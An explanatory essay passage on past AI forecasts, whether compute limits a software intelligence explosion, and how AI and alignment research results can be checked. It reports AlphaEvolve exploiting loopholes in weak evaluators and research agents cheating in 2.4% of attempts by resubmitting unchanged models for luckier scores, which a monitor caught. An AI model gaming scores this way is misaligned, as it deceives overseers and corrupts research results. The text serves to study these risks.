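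Gans and his co-authors had studied what radiologists do all day, and their book *Prediction Machines* had made a more cautious forecast than Hinton, who had reasoned from the one task he understood best. They listed five jobs that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine when they knew something it didn't.

### AlphaFold, new drugs and the Erdős problems

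When AlphaFold2 won the protein prediction contest in 2020, Andrei Lupas, a biologist who had assessed the entries, said it would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything". This often-quoted forecast has no date or measure, so nobody can show that it was wrong. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, AlphaFold had already helped Lupas find a structure that had troubled his laboratory for a decade, and he also expected it to change how he worked and which questions he tackled. So far, the evidence supports his forecast about research, since biologists have changed which proteins they study, but not his forecast about medicine.

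Demis Hassabis, who also heads the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun, as Quartz (2026) reported. But the company's president had talked in July 2025 about preparing for human trials, according to Nolan's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (2025), so human trials were clearly in its plans. The forecast failed as Hassabis first stated it, but this is weak evidence about AI drug design in general, because Insilico and others had put AI-designed drugs into trials years earlier.

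Claims about what AI has already done can also be too optimistic. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's search was still useful, because such papers are hard to find when they are scattered or use different terms for the same idea.

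The claim was false when Weil made it, but seven months later AI produced a result of the kind it described, when OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances. The episode showed that OpenAI had checked its claim badly, but it was a poor guide to what AI would do within a year.

### Doubts about learned weather models

In February 2021, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues wrote in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before neural networks could replace conventional forecasting. According to Chantry (2025), the first competitive learned models appeared only a year later, and Pangu-Weather and GraphCast followed by the end of 2022.

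Schultz and colleagues were less wrong than they appear, because they had asked the harder question of whether a network could do everything from raw observations to finished forecast. The learned models that weather services rely on still start from a physical model's analysis. Schultz and colleagues also gave no date and said that nobody could yet answer the question. They did wrongly expect success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks; the models that succeeded have very few.

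ECMWF misjudged the prospects of machine-learning forecasts more clearly. Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting*, recall that the early machine-learning models were only about as good as a physical model with a very coarse grid of around 200 km. The centre tentatively concluded that such forecasts were unlikely to go into operation, so it should not invest in them. ECMWF put one into operation in February 2025. The mistake probably did ECMWF little harm, because Huawei and Nvidia had made their models public and ECMWF's staff could test them immediately.

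### The odds of an Olympiad gold

Two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI gave probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so their forecasts can be graded more finely than yes-or-no predictions. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that the event had happened.

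Events with a chance of 8% happen about one time in twelve, so a single gold doesn't prove that 8% was a mistake. It does count in favour of whoever gave the higher probability. One way to measure by how much is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts. With Yudkowsky at 16%, the gold earned him

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

Without a gold, Christiano would have earned

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

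Under this rule, Christiano would have needed to be right on nearly eight such forecasts to make up for being wrong on one. His other forecast, which gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, did better, because OpenAI's model solved every problem except the last.

Other forecasters were at least as cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%.

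Reports of the odds just before the event differ. The Decoder reported that prediction markets put the chance under 20%, on slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI met. But Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which used Christiano's terms, stood at 82% in May 2025. The exact terms could make a large difference. For example, one official version of the challenge required developers to publish the AI before the contest, and OpenAI's model was unreleased. The gold would therefore have greatly surprised forecasters in 2022, but some thought it likely by 2025.

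Christiano warned in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. That history is a poor guide to progress once large companies start working on the problem. In June 2025, even Terence Tao thought that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

Expectations about research mathematics were also cautious. In October 2025 Tao thought that AI's most immediate use was in tedious tasks such as searching the literature, and that it had made only isolated progress on difficult questions. This was a fair description at the time, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof eleven months later. Tao gave no date, so it would be unfair to call his view a failed prediction.

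### Capabilities and practical effects

The table counts the start of a drug trial, or a weather service's use of a model, as a practical effect.

| Forecast | Type | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer proves an important theorem | Capability | 1968 | Done by 2026, if people may pose the theorem | Too optimistic |
| Schwartz, 1970: computers extend the doctor's intellect | Effect | 2000 | Few doctors used them for diagnosis | Too optimistic |
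| Drug companies, 1990s: faster chemistry brings many more drugs | Effect | None | One drug from a combinatorial library by mid-2006 | Too optimistic |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists | Capability | 2021 to 2026 | True for some images | Too optimistic |
| Hinton, 2016: hospitals need no new radiologists | Effect | 2021 to 2026 | A shortage of radiologists | Too optimistic |
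| Lupas, 2020: AlphaFold will change everything | Effect | None | Changed research more than medicine | Cannot be graded |
| Schultz and colleagues, 2021: learned forecasting needs fundamental breakthroughs | Capability | None | Competitive models in 2022, though not for the whole process | Too cautious |
| ECMWF, before 2022: learned forecasts are unlikely to enter operation | Effect | None | In operation in 2025 | Too cautious |
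| Tournament, 2022: 2.3% to 8.6% for an Olympiad gold | Capability | 2025 | Gold standard reached in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Hassabis, 2025: Isomorphic's drugs enter clinical trials | Effect | End of 2025 | No trial by mid-2026 | Too optimistic |
| Weil, 2025: GPT-5 has solved ten open Erdős problems | Capability | Already done | The solutions were in the literature | Too optimistic |
| Tao, 2025: AI will mainly help with tedious mathematics for now | Capability | None | Proofs of famous problems in 2026 | Too cautious |

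Of the six forecasts of capabilities, three were too optimistic and three were too cautious. Of the five forecasts of practical effects that could be graded, four were too optimistic. This suggests that people err in both directions about what AI will be able to do, but tend to expect practical effects too soon.

Eleven cases are far too few to establish this. If the seven "too optimistic" verdicts fell on the eleven forecasts at random, at least four would land on the five forecasts of practical effects with a probability of

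(35 × 4 + 21) / 462 ≈ 35%.

Here 462 is the number of ways to choose five forecasts out of eleven, and the numerator counts the choices with four or five optimistic forecasts. The cases aren't independent either, since Hinton and weather forecasting each appear twice. All of the cases were included because they were famous or surprising.

The 2022 tournament is a better test, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had come due. On three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected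 hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

These results fit the pattern, since carbon capture requires someone to build and pay for machines, while a higher benchmark score requires only a better program. But the tournament compared AI with a different technology, so the forecasters may have known less about AI or been too hopeful about the climate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

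A practical effect requires the capability first and then everything else it depends on, such as trials, factories or new rules. This is a stronger reason to expect the pattern than either set of cases. Suppose forecasters predict when capabilities will arrive to within five years, with no bias toward early or late. If an effect takes another ten years and they allow only three, it will arrive between 2 and 12 years later than they expect, so they will be too optimistic about every effect.

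The size of this error depends on the field. Machine-learning weather forecasts went into operation about three years after the first competitive models, while a new drug target still needs most of a decade of trials, however quickly a program finds it.

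## Whether computing power limits AI research as laboratories limit biology

AI research looks more like weather forecasting than drug development because its experiments are computer programs. Nobody has to grow a crystal, buy a solvent or wait a year to see how patients do. Researchers can copy a program for free and run a thousand versions at once. Some argue that if AI systems also learned to write these programs and interpret the results, nothing physical would slow them down, and AI research would speed up far more than biology has. The most extreme version of this argument predicts a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software, the better software makes AI a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

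AI experiments are software, but they run on chips that companies have to buy, house and power. Copying an AI agent that does research is free, but each copy also needs chips to run on. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. A company that runs more agents may therefore have fewer chips left for the experiments those agents propose. Mathematics comes closer to having no laboratory, because checking a proof usually takes little computing, whereas testing a new training method requires training a model with it.

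### What an AI experiment costs

In a typical small trial, researchers train a small model with one change to how it learns, such as a different order of training data, and compare its errors with those of a model trained without the change. If the change helps, they may do a *scaling study*, in which they train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the errors and extend it to the size of the model they want to build. The full training run comes last. It takes weeks or months, and few companies can afford to repeat it.

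Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations by a standard approximation, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the total 120·N². A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs a hundred times as much computing.

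Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with a billion parameters then takes about 83 chip-hours and costs about $170, and eight chips can do it overnight. Training a model with a trillion parameters costs a million times as much, about $170 million, and would take 50,000 chips ten weeks.

Together, the small and medium-sized runs use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

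The table compares AI research with the other fields, using the same $2 an hour for weather models.

| Experiment | Time | Cost | Running many at once | Dependence on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a protein structure | Months to years | $100,000 or more | Possible for different proteins | Each structure needs several steps in order |
| Train a learned weather model | About three days, then quick tests on past years | About $9,000 of chip time | As many as the chips allow | Low |
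| Test a chemical mixture | Hours to weeks | Mainly chemicals and staff time | Hundreds of samples on plates | High if software uses each batch to choose the next |
| Test a drug in patients | Two to four years per phase | Treating and monitoring dozens to thousands of patients | Limited by money and patients | Each phase waits for the one before |
| Train a small AI model | Hours to days | About $170 for a billion parameters | As many as the chips allow | Low within a batch |
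| Train the largest AI models | Weeks to months | About $170 million for a trillion parameters | One or a few | High, since the design rests on smaller runs |

AI research therefore covers most of the range between weather forecasting and drug trials. How much automation can speed it up depends largely on how much researchers can learn from runs that need little computing power.

### Computing power as the laboratory

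Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) They think an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only effort, but research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in software, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. If effort and experiments are complements, an acceleration can last only until a company runs short of chips and has to wait for factories to make more.

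Erdil and Barnett gauge the strength of this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which other economists estimated between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They also point out that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades without causing an explosion in research. They call the evidence low-quality and do not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

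Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both left Epoch AI by then, made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Besiroglu said that traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, roughly matching Moore's law, and that AI software began to improve faster when companies started buying far more computing power. New methods tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of the most important ones made better use of hardware. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which lets chips do more of the work in parallel.

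The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that two things can grow together without one causing the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. This suggests that good ideas can make up for some shortage of chips. Besiroglu's evidence also has other explanations. The laboratories with the most chips can hire the best researchers, and AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year as their computing power grew.

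Companies' spending is more direct evidence of how much they depend on chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites official American data showing that labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research in general. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models. If a company divides its money efficiently, each input's weight in the constant-elasticity formula equals its share of spending. With everything else fixed and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers could then speed up research in general about 17-fold at most, but AI research only 2.6-fold. By this measure, AI research depends more on computing power than the average science depends on its laboratories. The comparison is rough, since the salary estimate covers the cost of particular models and the elasticity may not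 be the same in both cases.

### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, replies to Epoch AI. He doubts that an elasticity of substitution estimated from factories applies to AI research. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could multiply the labour in AI research many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them think faster or better. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

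Small differences in the elasticity matter a great deal here. Davidson gives labour and computing power equal weight. The last column shows what happens if computing power has a weight of two thirds instead:

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up, equal weights | Greatest speed-up, two thirds on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

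Davidson finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He bases these judgments on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled help. If computing is given the heavier weight, a 30-fold limit would require an elasticity of about 0.89.

AI could make experiments smaller and choose them better, by dropping weak ideas before testing them and stopping failed runs early. There is some evidence that AI is becoming good at such choices. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI could also make code more efficient. If training a given model takes half as many operations,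 the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

Smaller experiments help only if their results hold at larger sizes. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. The team found that researchers had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest advances. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho writes that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

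Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why this matters. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power used for training, and C the resulting capability. If better algorithms help equally at every size, then C = A·T, and ever better algorithms can make up for a fixed number of chips. In an extreme version of the opposite case,

C = min(A, T) · T.

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. The paper notes, though, that companies had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs, because they kept buying more chips. A company that couldn't buy more might look for methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories do now.

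A sceptic can also object that more efficient code doesn't increase the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because companies use the savings to train larger models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, and software progress hasn't slowed. Recent growth rates fit his account. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of such runs that the chips could support has fallen by roughly a quarter each year. But companies were hiring quickly over the same period, and the extra people may have made up for having fewer experiments. This is evidence that researchers can substitute for large experiments to some extent, but it doesn't show how far.

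AI researchers' own guesses give Davidson some support. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight of them how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times faster. If that is right, the elasticity cannot be as low as 0.7 with two thirds of the weight on computing, because with those values even unlimited labour would make progress only 2.6 times faster. But these are only eight people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen.

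Davidson's overall estimate is a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. They therefore estimated

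ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where K is research computing, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of computing. The result was 2.58, which means that the two are strong substitutes.

They then counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, instead of counting operations. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

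A simple example shows how the same spending can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research computing per employee. A tenfold change in relative prices has raised the ratio of computing to people 100-fold, so

σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2.

Now suppose the company's largest models also need 100 times as much computing as before. An experiment of that size costs ten times as much as it did, and the company still runs the same number per employee. The tenfold change in price has not changed the ratio of experiments to people, so σ is 0. Which of the two answers is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models, and Davidson and his critics disagree about that too.

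Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with largest-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as similar throughout, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, which means that even unlimited researchers can speed up progress only so far without more computing power. The margin of error includes 1, so changing how one calculates the price of computing can remove most of the evidence for strong substitution.

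The data have other weaknesses, which Whitfill and Wu mostly acknowledge. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Lacking better data, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments implies that it used nine times as much for research as for training, though the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, because the method relies on changes over time. If the ratio has changed, both estimates of the elasticity could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments.

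Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, calls for experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

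### When a better tool outweighs the bottleneck

One advantage AI research has over the other sciences is that when AI finds a faster way to train AI, the next system can be a better researcher. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. In biology, AlphaFold2 helps researchers study proteins, but their discoveries don't make AlphaFold2 better.

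Such a loop does not have to accelerate, because improvements also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency so that it doubles when training a model to a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. They ask by what percentage the speed of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of people and chips fixed. If efficiency doubles, the speed must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, so the loop accelerates only if the answer is above 1%. At 1.2%, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last, while at 0.8%, each takes 15% longer.

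To see which side of this line AI research is on, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assumed that each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort, because both had recently tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%.

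Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a true fourfold gain would apply only to people's work. If people contribute a third of research inputs and the elasticity of substitution is 1, total effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

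Other assumptions favour acceleration. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate the authors list is tenfold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The authors' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable but far from certain. They also expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves.

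A loop that sustains itself at first can later run into the compute bottleneck. With equal weights on AI labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1% more AI labour initially raises research effort by 0.5%. Once AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. With an elasticity of 0.83, AI labour has to grow 100,000-fold before its effect falls that low. Improvements in AI could therefore outweigh the bottleneck for a long time if Davidson is right about the elasticity, but only briefly if the figure from manufacturing applies.

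Whitfill and Wu show that for the acceleration to continue indefinitely on a fixed number of chips, the elasticity must generally be at least 1 and ideas must not become harder to find too quickly. An elasticity below 1 would be enough only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Some forecasts are more optimistic. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra money pays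 for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Whether bottlenecks prevent this depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that separates two kinds of improvement, much as Benjamin Jones's model does. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model covers only how AI replaces human thinking, and by design it leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

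A small test suggests that AI labour can also run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain, and their returns diminish more slowly. The result comes from a single run on one task, and better agents may get further.

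More chips would relieve the bottleneck, but electricity, money and local opposition may limit how fast companies can add them. In the first three months of 2026, opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects. Time can also limit research, even when chips are plentiful. If each generation of models takes ten weeks to train and researchers need its results to design the next, a company can complete only about five generations a year, however many automated researchers it runs.

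## Whether results in AI and alignment research can be checked

Some results in AI research are nearly as easy to check as a proof in Lean, while others are harder to check than a new drug. An AI experiment can finish overnight and produce a number, such as the time a program took or the share of questions a model answered correctly, but that number may not measure what researchers care about.

| Aim | How researchers check a result | Closest case in other sciences |
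|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Run it and compare its speed and output with the old version's | Proofs, if the tests cover every case |
| Lower training loss | Measure the model's errors in predicting text it has not seen | Weather forecasts, which get a quick and regular verdict |
| Higher benchmark scores | Grade the model's answers to a fixed set of questions | Materials, where a good match can mislead |
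| General usefulness | Wait to see whether people use the model or build on the method | Drugs, which have proxies now and the outcome later |
| Safety | Look for bad behaviour where it can do no harm | Drugs, but without a safe trial of the final outcome |

### AlphaEvolve's automatic score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems near the top of this table. A user gives it a simple starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any attempt. Language models then propose changes to the starting program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system puts some of the best versions into the prompts for the next round (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

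Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It also cut the training time of Google's language model, Gemini, by 1% by making one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster. By Amdahl's law, that routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own figures, but it can check them easily because it runs the code.

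AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the best previous general method, from 1969, needs 49. Anyone can check the new method by expanding its formulas. The reduction grows with size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 matrix of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way. Matrices with 4,096 rows can be divided six times, so the new method needs (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as the 1969 method, or about 12% fewer. Its use was limited because complex numbers are slower to multiply than ordinary ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives an equivalent method that doesn't need complex numbers.

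An automatic score is reliable only if the evaluator is. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere might test it at only 1,000 points, and the system could then score well with a function that dips below zero between them. The team concluded that the choice of evaluator was critical. They also found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems that needed the right combination of standard ideas, and was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea.

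### Scores that mislead

Programming benchmarks also grade answers automatically, but one of the best known had faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems and counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore solve all 500 problems correctly and still score only about 84%.

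OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have passed by remembering the answers. The faulty tests lower models' scores and the leaked problems raise them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of both errors. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

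*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, argues that the important question about an AI experiment is which score went up. Researchers can accidentally train on test questions or choose a benchmark that happens to suit their method. The essay's examples include ChatGPT flattering its users and the performance of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It concludes that the only final test of a new method is whether other people use it or build on it in the long run.

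### Research questions without a score

No benchmark can grade an answer to an open research question, so AI conferences rely on reviewers, who often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They sought better-informed judges by asking the original authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for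 experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

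The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small datasets that were artificial or picked by hand, and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

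The agents also had an AI reviewer, which pointed out many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better, so someone who checked only for false results could have missed what was wrong with the papers.

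If AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward, much as they use Lean's. This experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same faults. This makes it less likely that the faults came from one model or one piece of software. But two research questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders, as they disclose, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers.

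### Alignment failures with a score

Some tasks in alignment research can be scored automatically. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip.

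The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five tests. On each test, the measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 33%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

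For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents didn't know about. Most of the gains held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. Several different tests together were therefore a much better guide to the model's behaviour than any one of them.

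The best AI method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made suggestions. The agents usually needed less than a working day to do this. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI method's score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well the method works.

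The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. A monitoring program caught these attempts, and none became a reported method, but the team warns that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the main study's results on hidden tests.

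The design works only if someone has already described a failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so agents could not try 150 remedies for them in a weekend.

### The outcome nobody can test safely

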